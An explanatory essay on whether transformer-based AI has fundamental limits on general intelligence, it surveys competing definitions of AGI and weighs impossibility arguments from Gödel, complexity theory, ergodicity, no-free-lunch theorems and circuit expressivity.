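# Whether current AI architectures have fundamental limits on general intelligence

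## What the claim says and what would count as a limit

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with the breadth of human intellectual ability. Most current attempts to build one start from large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Some researchers think this approach cannot succeed, however much data and computing power companies put into it. In January 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and Turing Award winner Yann LeCun said in separate remarks at the World Economic Forum in Davos that LLMs are not a path to human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026). Hassabis said today's systems are "nowhere near" that level.

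Bakshi (2026) goes further in *What General Intelligence Requires*, arguing that neither more scaling nor any single architectural advance can produce AGI. In Bakshi's view, general intelligence must satisfy several unrelated kinds of constraint (computational, evolutionary, legal and economic), and progress on one brings no progress on the others. Bakshi, a lawyer, presents these as candidate constraints and accepts that some may be soluble. Even if all of them hold, several advances together might still produce AGI.

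OpenAI takes the opposite view. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model likely marks the onset of AGI, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Franzen (2026), *'Welcome to the AGI era'*.

It is unclear how much of the disagreement is about machines rather than definitions. "Current architecture", "general intelligence" and "cannot" each have several meanings, so a person can accept the claim on one reading and deny it on another.

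### How current systems work

Nearly every LLM is a transformer, a neural network design that researchers at Google published in 2017. Text enters the network as tokens, each roughly a word or part of one. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings information from earlier positions in the text into each position. The network computes how relevant each earlier position is, converts these scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the earlier positions' contents. After the last layer, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it uses the same number of layers whether the next token is easy or hard to work out.

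Training starts from random weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. At each position in real text, the training program takes the probability *p* that the network gave to the token that actually followed and computes a penalty of −log *p*. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. A procedure called gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty, and the program repeats this over trillions of tokens. Scaling up this stage with more data and computing, but much the same design, was the dominant route towards AGI from 2019 to 2024, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of machine intelligence.

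In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers give the model problems, let it write complete answers and score them. The score comes from either an automatic check, such as whether a program runs or a sum is right, or a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Training then makes high-scoring answers more probable. The resulting model no longer simply imitates its training text, so the objection that "it only predicts the next word" fits the first stage better than the second.

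In 2022 researchers found that models reason better if they write out intermediate steps before answering, a method they called chain of thought. It helps partly because each new token takes another forward pass, and the model reads back what it has already written. Writing a thousand tokens of working therefore gives the model a thousand passes in sequence, compared with one for an immediate one-token answer. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to write long chains of thought.

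The last part is the harness, the software around the model. It gives the model its inputs, stores notes, runs the tools the model calls (such as searching the web or running code) and returns the results as more text. The weights usually do not change during use, so anything the system learns while working lasts only in the text that the harness keeps.

### Three meanings of "architecture"

A claim that transformers cannot do a certain thing may be about a single forward pass, a model that writes out its reasoning, or an agent, meaning a model whose harness gives it memory and tools. A limit on a single forward pass does not necessarily apply to the other two, just as most people can multiply two seven-digit numbers on paper even though few can do it in their heads.

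These differences affect results. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that in March 2026, LLMs without reasoning steps still did poorly on the 2019 grid puzzles on which OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, had made their breakthrough. Memory matters as much as reasoning steps. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a change that let GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories, without changing its weights. The model then solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

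But a model's score with a harness may partly reflect the ingenuity of the people who built the harness, and the ARC Prize Foundation has evidence that it sometimes does. The Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of its public games and then tried them on the others. With one of these harnesses, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. Such uneven gains suggest a strategy for particular puzzles, and the Foundation reasonably does not count them as progress towards general intelligence.

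A general tool for keeping notes is a different matter, and the line between model and harness moves over time. According to the Foundation, chain of thought began as scaffolding that outside researchers built around GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into o1. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result on the ARC-AGI-3 test to the harness, but that attribution depends on where one draws the line. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the harness preserved the model's reasoning and managed long conversations, but contained no strategies for the games.

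While it played, Astra wrote itself compact symbolic descriptions of each game's rules and objects. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found this "vindicating" because he has campaigned for nearly a decade for AI that uses symbolic world models, but he added that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is. A defender of LLMs could cite the same notes as proof that no new architecture was needed. Both readings fit the facts, because a network could be limited in what it does internally while the agent compensates by writing notes.

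The agent matters most for the question of AGI, since companies now build and sell agents. A limit on the forward pass counts as a limit on the agent only if someone also shows that reasoning steps, memory and tools cannot get around it.

### What "general intelligence" means

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) classifies definitions of AGI in two ways. The first is by whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or must be able to learn them. The second is by whether the tasks are anything at all, anything humans can do, or only what is important or valuable.

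In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) define AGI by breadth, as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. They measure this with the kinds of cognitive tests that psychologists give to people, and report a score from 0 to 100%. OpenAI uses an economic definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

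ARC Prize objects to definitions of this second sort. Its *ARC-AGI Series* argues that skill at a task depends on prior knowledge and experience, so a developer with unlimited training data can "buy" skill for a system that generalizes badly. ARC Prize instead defines AGI as a system that could "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Efficiency here means how much experience the learner needs, which ARC Prize measures by counting the moves a player takes to master an unfamiliar game.

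Whether the frontier models of early 2026 had general intelligence depended on the definition. In February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that they did in a Nature comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* According to Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California, leading LLMs had already met the first two of the comment's tiers of evidence: adequate conversation, and then expert performance such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. In March, ARC Prize launched its test of unfamiliar games. People could solve every game, but the best model scored 0.50%.

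GPT-6 Astra overcame that failure within six months, but the disagreement continued. ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra's result a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI, arguing that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed-ended goals.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compared the definitions more systematically by testing the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under performance-based definitions but not under those based on psychometric profiles or learning efficiency. It could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that machines were actually replacing workers. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025 and one person did all the scoring, so the results are a better guide to how the definitions differ than to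 where any current system stands.

LeCun would drop the word "general". He argues that humans are specialists who think they are generalists because they cannot see what they are unable to do. In an interview reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he gives the example of chess, which people play poorly because they lack the memory to search many lines of play. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, extend this to Magnus Carlsen, who they say is good at chess only compared with other people. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, but said the brain could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems with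 the time, memory and attention they actually have.

Hassabis replied that AI foundation models, like brains, are approximate Turing machines, that is, general-purpose computers. If that theoretical capacity were enough for general intelligence, today's models would already have it, yet a few weeks later he said they were nowhere near AGI. The gap he has in mind must therefore concern what a system learns with realistic resources. On LeCun's side, Goldfeder and colleagues also focus on learning, and would judge an AI by how quickly it learns new tasks and how wide a range it can learn. This is close to ARC Prize's definition but isn't limited to tasks humans can do. LeCun can therefore give up the word "general" without weakening his claim about LLMs, which he also bases on separate arguments about world models, internal representations that let a system predict the effects of its actions.

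### Five kinds of sceptical argument

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts arguments against LLMs by the kind of failure alleged. His standard is human-level language generation, which he admits is hard to define. One possible definition is output that even experts cannot tell from a person's in any setting.

Some critics argue that no computer program could do this. Roger Penrose bases such an argument on Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Others grant that a suitable program exists but argue that it would take impossibly long to run. Jerry Fodor suggested this about working out which of one's beliefs a new event bears on. Critics who argue from learnability accept that the program exists and runs fast enough, but deny that an LLM could find it from any feasible amount of data. Iris van Rooij and colleagues offered a proof of this in 2024, which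 Guerzhoy disputes. Critics who argue from representation claim that no setting of the network's weights would work. Guerzhoy puts the description of LLMs as "stochastic parrots" here, because it likens them to simple models that predict each word from the last few, and such a model cannot add two arbitrary whole numbers. Finally, some critics allege a category error, arguing that human language is not a computational process, so a computer cannot be doing the same thing.

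Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many of these arguments are ultimately about learnability. LeCun says that LLMs lack world models, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl says that they cannot reason about interventions. Neither claim shows that a neural network could not contain the missing mechanism. Mathematicians have proved that large enough networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, so the open question is whether training on text would produce the mechanism.

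This finding depends partly on Guerzhoy's method, because he reads any claim that LLMs lack a certain mechanism as a claim about learnability unless its author indicates otherwise. A sceptic may have meant something stronger. The approximation theorems also apply to networks as large as the task requires, so they don't establish what a transformer of a given size can do in one forward pass. That is a question of expressivity, meaning which functions a network could compute with the right weights. The finding is still useful because learnability depends on data, scale and training method, which developers change from year to year.

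### Limits in principle, limits of cost and present gaps

An architecture has a limit in principle if no weights, data or amount of computing would enable it to do a given task. It has a practical limit if enough resources would enable it to do the task, but nobody can supply them or nobody would find it worthwhile. A present gap is just a task that systems do not yet do.

People often mistake a present gap for a limit in principle. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller reported that GPT-2 could not correctly complete the prompt "Three plus five equals", and argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM". GPT-3, which OpenAI published the same year, could do such sums. Guerzhoy's two possible explanations are that scaling had not yet reached its limits, or that a model can learn something like a world model from text alone. Under either explanation, Bender and Koller were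 wrong to infer a limit on all pure language models from GPT-2's failure.

Limits of cost are harder to classify. The ARC Prize Foundation wrote in spring 2026 that reasoning models can automate any field in which the underlying model has enough knowledge and an exact check on correctness is available, but that assembling the knowledge and building the checks is expensive. For someone who defines AGI by breadth, the question is then whether investors will pay for this work in each field. The Foundation sees the expense as evidence that the models fall short of AGI, because its definition requires learning as efficiently as people do. A limit of cost can also become an absolute limit in practice. If the data a learner needs doubles with every small step in difficulty, the expense soon exceeds any budget.

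The three kinds of limit require different evidence. One failed test is enough to establish a present gap, but it is weak evidence about the next model. Establishing a limit of cost requires a measured trend and some reason to think that better methods will not change it. Establishing a limit in principle requires a proof that covers both the agent and the network inside it.

### How the claim bears on alignment research

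Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their designers or users intend. Some people who accept the claim about limits use it to argue against this research. One argument is that if the current approach cannot lead to AGI, the dangers of AGI are remote and research on controlling it is premature. Another is that AGI will come from a different design, so what researchers learn from LLMs will not apply to it. However, some alignment research does not depend on whether the claim is true. As Aguilera Briones points out, work on the behaviour and risks of particular systems proceeds without anyone having to decide whether they are AGI.

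## Arguments that no machine, or no learner from data, can match human intelligence

A proof that no computer program could match human intelligence would apply to transformers, the agents built on them, and any future design. Several people have attempted one, and the oldest attempt uses a theorem of logic.

### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems, precise enough for a machine to check every step. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any such system F that contains basic arithmetic, a sentence G that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. If F is consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its negation, then F cannot prove G, so G is true.

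The Oxford philosopher John Lucas turned this into an argument about minds in 1961. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline:

1. A machine that produces mathematical theorems is equivalent to some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, the machine cannot produce F's Gödel sentence G.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
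4. So the mathematician is not equivalent to that machine, or, by the same reasoning, to any other.

Guerzhoy points out in his taxonomy of sceptical arguments that Penrose suggests thinking may be a computational process of some kind, but one that a Turing machine could not carry out. Penrose looks for this process in the quantum physics of the brain, and does not think that minds are supernatural.

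The problem is in step 3, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1960. The mathematician can prove only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency. Most mathematicians are confident that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but the argument requires a system that captures everything a given human being would ever accept as proved. Nobody has written down such a system or knows whether it would be consistent.

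People have been wrong about consistency before. Gottlob Frege built arithmetic on axioms he took to be evident truths of logic, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction. If human mathematical judgement is inconsistent somewhere, Gödel's theorem does not apply to it and the argument based on the theorem fails. If it is consistent but nobody can prove so, a machine with the same abilities would be in the same position. Gödel's theorem has no exception for people, and neither does Löb's theorem, by which a consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, class both theorems among the limits on perfect certainty.

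Step 1 is also a poor description of current AI. A computer running an LLM follows exact rules for producing text, but under those rules the model can output truths, falsehoods and the Gödel sentence of any formal system. It guesses, makes mistakes and corrects some of them, much as mathematicians do. Alan Turing said in 1947 that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent.

The argument from Gödel's theorem still has supporters. *Minding the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms*, published in January 2026, applies it to Kruskal's tree theorem, which states that in any infinite sequence of finite trees, some tree fits inside a later one. The article claims that a computer cannot construct the proof, and so arguably cannot understand it, although it can check a proof in set theory. That ability undermines the claim, because a computer that can check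 any proof in set theory can also check every possible string of symbols in order of length until it reaches a proof of Kruskal's theorem. The search would take absurdly long, but Gödel's theorem does not concern how long a computation takes.

### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend a different impossibility claim, which they first set out at length in a 2022 book. They call themselves strict materialists. In their view the obstacle is that mathematics cannot supply the models that an intelligent machine would have to run. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a reply by a computer scientist at Smith's own university, reconstructs the book's argument roughly as follows:

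1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software, which takes a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
3. It is mathematically impossible to model a complex system in this way.
4. So AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense. A complex system evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts and has no fixed set of possible states. They contrast it with a "logic system", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. A complicated machine such as a jet engine need not be complex in this sense.

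The formal core of Landgrebe and Smith's case is ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the time average of a quantity X along one very long history approaches E[X], its average over every history that could have occurred. Many processes are not ergodic, and Landgrebe and Smith borrow a simple example from the physicist Ole Peters.

Each round of a gamble multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But over many rounds a single player wins about half the time, and one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical factor per round is therefore √0.9, or about 0.949, a loss of roughly 5%. After 100 rounds, players who started with $100 have about $13,000 on average because a few have won enormous amounts, while the typical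 player has about 50 cents.

Landgrebe and Smith base their argument about machine learning on a standard assumption of statistics, that a low error rate on training data is a guide to future performance only if future cases come from the same distribution as past ones. They argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the future will always contain situations that the training data did not, and no sample of human behaviour, however large, could be adequate.

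Landgrebe and Smith's own example shows that a non-ergodic process can still be learned. Wealth in the gamble is non-ergodic, yet anyone who records a few hundred rounds can work out the two multipliers and their odds, and from these the fate of the typical player, because the rule stays the same from round to round. Landgrebe and Smith do warn that the example does not generalize to real complex systems, which they think lack recurrent patterns of this sort. But then their argument depends on the lack of patterns, and non-ergodicity by itself proves little. They would have to show that human life has too few patterns to learn from, when much of it (grammar, arithmetic, what drivers do at a red light) plainly has plenty.

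#### Their answers to two objections

Defenders of neural networks often appeal to the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and colleagues proved in 1989. With enough units, a network with a single layer between input and output can approximate any continuous function to within any margin of error above zero, everywhere on a closed and bounded region, provided that the units' response curve is not a polynomial. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, a large enough network can represent it.

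Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, not that training on finite data would find them. They are right, so the theorem does not prove that AGI is feasible. They also argue, less convincingly, that the theorem covers fixed functions on bounded regions, whereas the world keeps changing and may offer no stable function to approximate. But a function from everything a person has experienced so far to what the person does next can stay the same while the world changes, because the changes appear in the input. This still leaves open whether training could find such a function with a feasible amount of data.

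The other objection comes from physics. According to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985, a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system, although simulating a quantum system this way requires a quantum computer. The brain is a physical system, so a computer could in principle simulate it, and the simulation should be able to do whatever the brain does.

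Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is an unproved conjecture. They also point out that a simulation needs equations and a starting state, and that nobody could obtain these for the roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles of a brain, let alone for the environment it constantly exchanges energy and information with. Both replies are fair, and the second is a good reason not to expect AGI from an atom-by-atom simulation of a brain.

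Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system and still could not forecast an open environment. This reply weakens their case, because people cannot forecast an open environment either. A machine that did exactly as well as one human brain would have human-level intelligence, which they hold to be impossible.

#### What kind of "cannot"

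Rapaport's main criticism is that the argument shifts between two meanings of "cannot": what he calls the epistemic sense, that no *known* mathematical method can model complex systems, and the logical sense, that no such method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean the second, and compare their claim with Turing's proof that no program can decide for every program whether it will ever stop (the halting problem). But Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists, and Landgrebe and Smith derive no contradiction. According to Rapaport, they instead survey methods that fail and appeal to the authority of physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg for the view that no mathematical revolution will make such modelling possible. Physicists could have said the same about motion before Newton and Leibniz developed calculus. Rapaport also notes that the textbook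 Landgrebe and Smith rely on for their account of complex systems describes such systems as "algorithmic".

Rapaport also objects to the standard they set. They write that inexact predictions are not enough for a machine meant to replace people at complex tasks in natural surroundings, and that self-driving cars would need the reliability of a mathematical proof. Human drivers have never met that standard. Rapaport argues that all models leave things out, and that a creature that ignored nothing would be too overwhelmed to act.

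The argument would also rule out human intelligence, since people face the same changing world and learn from finite past experience. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. But they also hold that the brain is a purely physical system. Some physical systems can therefore respond in this way, so the nature of the environment cannot be what stops a computer. That leaves their claim that nobody can write down an adequate model of the brain or obtain one by training.

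Matching human intelligence probably does not require emulating a brain. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a brain, which means going through the same internal steps, from simulating it, which means producing the same outputs from the same inputs. Most AI researchers want only simulation, and would settle for outputs somewhere within the human range. *Automating the practice of science* answers a similar worry about automating research with two examples. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, and LLMs produce coherent language although scientists cannot fully explain how people do so. The second example counts against Landgrebe and Smith, whose book held that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately throughout a conversation. By July 2023 Rapaport had observed that ChatGPT arguably did this, though he denied that it understood a word.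 He expects AGI to need explicit symbolic reasoning as well as statistical learning.

Landgrebe and Smith now describe LLMs as partial models that mostly get syntax right. They predict that machines will fail on token sequences absent from their training material. This is false if taken literally, because almost any long prompt is a new sequence, and LLMs answer such prompts constantly. If they mean that machines will fail on unfamiliar kinds of problem, the prediction is a serious hypothesis that experiments will have to decide. Landgrebe and Smith discuss benchmark failures at length but grant that these would not prove their thesis.

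### The Ingenia Theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant that human thought is a form of computation and that a program with human-like behaviour exists. But they claim to have proved that nobody could feasibly find such a program by learning from human data.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many samples as she likes of how people behave in different situations. The data contain no errors and no bias. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her problem, which the paper calls AI-by-Learning, has this form:

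The inputs are a size limit K and a way of sampling pairs (s, b) from a distribution D. Here s is a situation, written as a string of at most n bits, and b is a behaviour.

*Task:* find, with probability at least δ(n), a program A no longer than K for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B(s)] ≥ |B(s)| / |B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours and B(s) is the set of those that people might show in situation s, so |B(s)|/|B| is the chance that a random guess would pass as human. The quantities δ(n) and ε(n) can be very small, as long as they do not shrink faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. Dr Ingenia therefore needs only a slight chance of finding a program that does slightly better than guessing. According to the "Ingenia Theorem", even this is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n.

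The proof ties the problem to another one, Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no connection with psychology. In Perfect-vs-Chance, one can sample strings of n bits, each labeled 0 or 1, and must decide which of two cases holds, knowing in advance that one of them does. In the first, some efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label. In the second, no program of that size beats a coin toss by more than a negligible amount, 1/2^(n^(1−c)) for a constant c between 0 and 1. Although the two cases are very different, the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is NP-hard. A fast method for doing so would yield fast methods for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

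Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone with a Perfect-vs-Chance problem could give her the samples, calling the strings "situations" and the labels "behaviours", and set K equal to k. They could then run her method enough times, test each program it returns on fresh samples, and keep the one with the best score. That score will very probably be noticeably above one half if a perfect predictor exists, and will not be if none exists. This procedure would solve a problem that is supposed to be intractable, so the fast learning method cannot exist.

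The procedure uses random samples, so this last step, the contradiction with Hirahara's result, holds only if fast randomized algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP. Theorists widely believe this assumption, written NP ⊄ BPP, but nobody has proved it.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system engineers produce in the near future must be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks. They say the same holds for models of single capacities such as language or reasoning. Building intelligence piece by piece would not help, they argue, because a tractable way of assembling the pieces would be a tractable way of building the whole.

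#### Whose behaviour the proof is about

The proof is sound for the problem as formally stated. Guerzhoy (2024) objects in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that this is the wrong problem. The original paper introduces D as the distribution of human behaviour, but its proof requires Dr Ingenia's method to work on whatever samples the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies, so D becomes any distribution from which a fast program can sample. A method that learns human behaviour might fail on most of those distributions, so its failure there would not show that learning human behaviour is impossible. The proof establishes that no fast method can learn every efficiently computable function from examples, which theorists have known in broad terms since Leslie Valiant founded computational learning theory in 1984.

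Guerzhoy argues that the proof must contain an error because the same reasoning would rule out tasks that machines can already learn. The proof uses no facts about human beings, so "human behaviour" can be replaced throughout with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs sorted by what they depict. The conclusion would then be that no machine could feasibly learn to classify these photographs, but a neural network learned to do so in 2012. A similar substitution would "prove" that no machine could learn to tell dark images from bright ones, which only requires averaging the pixel values.

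Van Rooij and colleagues argue that their result is a lower bound on the real difficulty because Dr Ingenia has every advantage over real engineers. But they also give her a harder job, because she must succeed on every distribution. Guerzhoy compares this with satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Satisfiability is NP-complete in general, but a fast algorithm exists for formulas whose clauses contain only two variables. Likewise, the difficulty of learning every distribution doesn't show that human behaviour is hard to learn, because human behaviour has particular structure. For example, chess moves obey the rules of chess, and sentences mostly obey grammar.

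The 2024 article offers a possible answer. It notes that people with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation, so human behaviour might include unlearnable behaviour, such as the output of a good cipher. Guerzhoy considers a similar repair and finds two difficulties. If the data include the written working, the procedure may be easy to learn. If they leave out something essential, such as a secret key, the task becomes impossible but also uninteresting, since another person could not predict the output either. He does not claim that human behaviour is learnable, only that proving anything about it would first require a mathematical definition, which nobody has provided.

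If the theorem really applied to human behaviour, it would also seem to rule out children learning to behave like human beings. The paper that presents it assumes that a child's brain is a kind of computer, and children come to behave like human beings after limited experience. The theorem allows Dr Ingenia any method, including one with as much built-in knowledge as a newborn has. A defender could answer that the theorem is about how the computation required grows with the complexity of situations, while a child only has to deal with situations of a certain size. That is true, but AI systems also only need to deal with situations of that size. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, makes the general point that complexity theory mostly describes the limiting behaviour of fully general solutions, and so sets no practical bounds on AI or on people.

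Problems can be intractable in the worst case while most of the instances that people care about are manageable. According to Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), AI and other advances have brought most of the benefits that people once expected only if P equalled NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly could also be solved quickly. Cryptographic codes have meanwhile stayed unbroken.

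### No free lunch

Guerzhoy's reply relies on human behaviour having structure that a suitable learner could exploit. The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s (some of them with William Macready), can seem to rule out such a learner. As Brcic and Yampolskiy summarize the theorems, all induction algorithms perform equally well under a uniform distribution over induction problems.

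Suppose, for example, that there are four possible inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and that a learner has seen the labels of three. Two labellings fit what it has seen, one with 0 for the fourth input and one with 1. If both are equally likely, any prediction of the fourth label has a 50% chance of being right, whether it comes from a transformer, a statistician or a coin toss. The same holds with more inputs and more data if all labellings are equally likely, because for every labelling that makes a prediction about an unseen input right, there is an equally likely one that makes it wrong.

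One argument against AGI is that no learner from data is generally intelligent, because a general intelligence would have to learn well across all problems, and no learner, averaged over all problems, does better than guessing on cases it has not seen.

The conclusion is true if "all problems" means every mathematically possible one with equal weight, but no human is generally intelligent in that sense either. Most of those problems belong to worlds where the past gives no information about the future, and bread that nourished people yesterday is as likely as not to poison them today. The actual world is far more regular, so a learner can do well in it by having the right inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some of the solutions that fit the data over others. For example, convolutional networks, the type that learned ImageNet in 2012, detect the same small patterns at every position in an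 image. This suits photographs, where a cat can appear anywhere in the frame, but it would be useless for data in which the meaning of a pattern depended entirely on its position.

The theorems rule out a learner that works equally well in every conceivable world, which is close to what LeCun means when he calls human intelligence specialized. They leave open whether some bias suits the problems that people face. Guerzhoy observes that a good model exists for any particular computable function, and that nobody has proved it impossible to find a good bias for AGI. He adds that nobody may ever find one. Finding out whether transformers have a good enough bias requires studying both transformers and the world.

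### The argument from evolution

Natural selection produced the human brain's biases without foresight or any model of how a brain works. This is the most direct reply to the claim that no physical process could produce general intelligence, and it is especially strong against the premise that a builder must first be able to predict what the brain will do.

Guerzhoy turns the intractability argument into a dilemma. Suppose that producing organisms with human-level language is computationally intractable if P ≠ NP. A physical process did produce such organisms, so either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place on Earth. He would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP than accept the unlikely event, a position that is unpopular among theorists but not absurd.

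The dilemma leaves out the possibility that a search could be feasible for evolution but far beyond a company's resources. Intractability concerns how the required computation grows with problem size, and evolution had to solve only one problem of one size, with some four billion years and the whole surface of a planet to do it. Evolution's success on Earth also does not show how likely that success was, because there are observers only where evolution produced intelligence. Guerzhoy himself mentions this selection effect.

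However, engineers do not need to repeat evolution's whole search. They can choose what to select for, whereas natural selection favours only survival and reproduction, and they can train on an immense written record of what intelligent beings have already worked out. Nobody knows how much of the search these advantages save. The example of evolution does not refute Penrose, since brains might have evolved to use physical processes that computers cannot imitate, though he has not shown that they did. It also gives no particular reason to think that gradient descent on text would bring LLMs to human-level intelligence with a feasible amount of computation, because evolution produced intelligence in animals that had to use their bodies to find food and avoid being eaten.

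## What theorems show about transformers and next-token prediction

General arguments about machines leave open whether transformers have a limit. A transformer has a precise mathematical description, so theorists can prove things about what it can compute. Many of these proofs are sound, but each covers a simplified model of the network, and how far the result applies to a working AI system depends on the simplifications.

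### What one forward pass can compute

Theorists usually compare a transformer with a Boolean circuit, a network of gates that each take in bits (0s and 1s) and output one bit. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates between input and output. Because gates that do not depend on each other can work at the same time, depth measures how many steps have to happen one after another.

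TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. Gates in the same layer work at the same time, so a longer input doesn't require more sequential steps. The number of gates can grow, but no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, these circuits have threshold gates, which check whether at least, or at most, a certain number of their inputs are 1.

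A standard test problem is parity, which means deciding whether the number of 1s in a string of bits is odd. For 1101 the answer is yes, because it has three. A TC0 circuit can find the answer by counting. For every odd number k, one threshold gate checks whether the string has at least k 1s and another checks whether it has at most k. If both checks succeed, the count is exactly k, and a final gate outputs 1 if this happens for any odd k. Longer strings need more gates but no more rounds. In the early 1980s Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved that circuits of reasonable size with a fixed number of rounds cannot compute parity if they have only AND, OR and NOT gates. This weaker class of circuits is called AC0.

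Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a single forward pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC0. Their proof converts the transformer into a circuit by replacing each layer with a few layers of gates. The averaging in attention is the hardest part to convert, but threshold gates can do it in a fixed number of layers. Since the number of layers in the transformer does not grow with the length of the text, neither does the depth of the circuit. The proof assumes that each number inside the network has at most about log n bits for an input of n tokens, which is enough to store a position in the text but not the whole text. Real networks use a fixed 16 or 32 bits, so for long inputs the assumption allows more precision than they have.

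Parity is in TC0, so this theorem does not rule it out. The problems that seem to lie outside TC0 are ones in which each step depends on the result of the last. Examples are finding where five different objects under five cups end up after a long list of shuffles, whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets, and whether a set of if-then rules leads to a contradiction. Nobody knows how to solve any of these in a fixed number of rounds.

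Nobody has proved that a transformer cannot play the shell game in a single forward pass. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, an August 2026 survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta, lists as open whether TC0 contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P). Most theorists would be astonished if it did, but the impossibility claim depends on that belief. Impossibility has been proved for a different problem, computing the permanent of a grid of numbers. To compute it, you choose one entry from each row and column, multiply the chosen entries together, and add up the products for every possible choice. As Merrill and Sabharwal note, Eric Allender proved in 1999 that the permanent lies outside the strictest version of TC0, and later work placed transformers inside that version. But theorists do not expect any computer to calculate large permanents quickly,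 so this is hardly a special weakness of transformers.

Like the Ingenia Theorem, this result applies as inputs grow longer and gives no length at which failures must begin, so a network might still solve the shell game perfectly for every list of up to a thousand shuffles.

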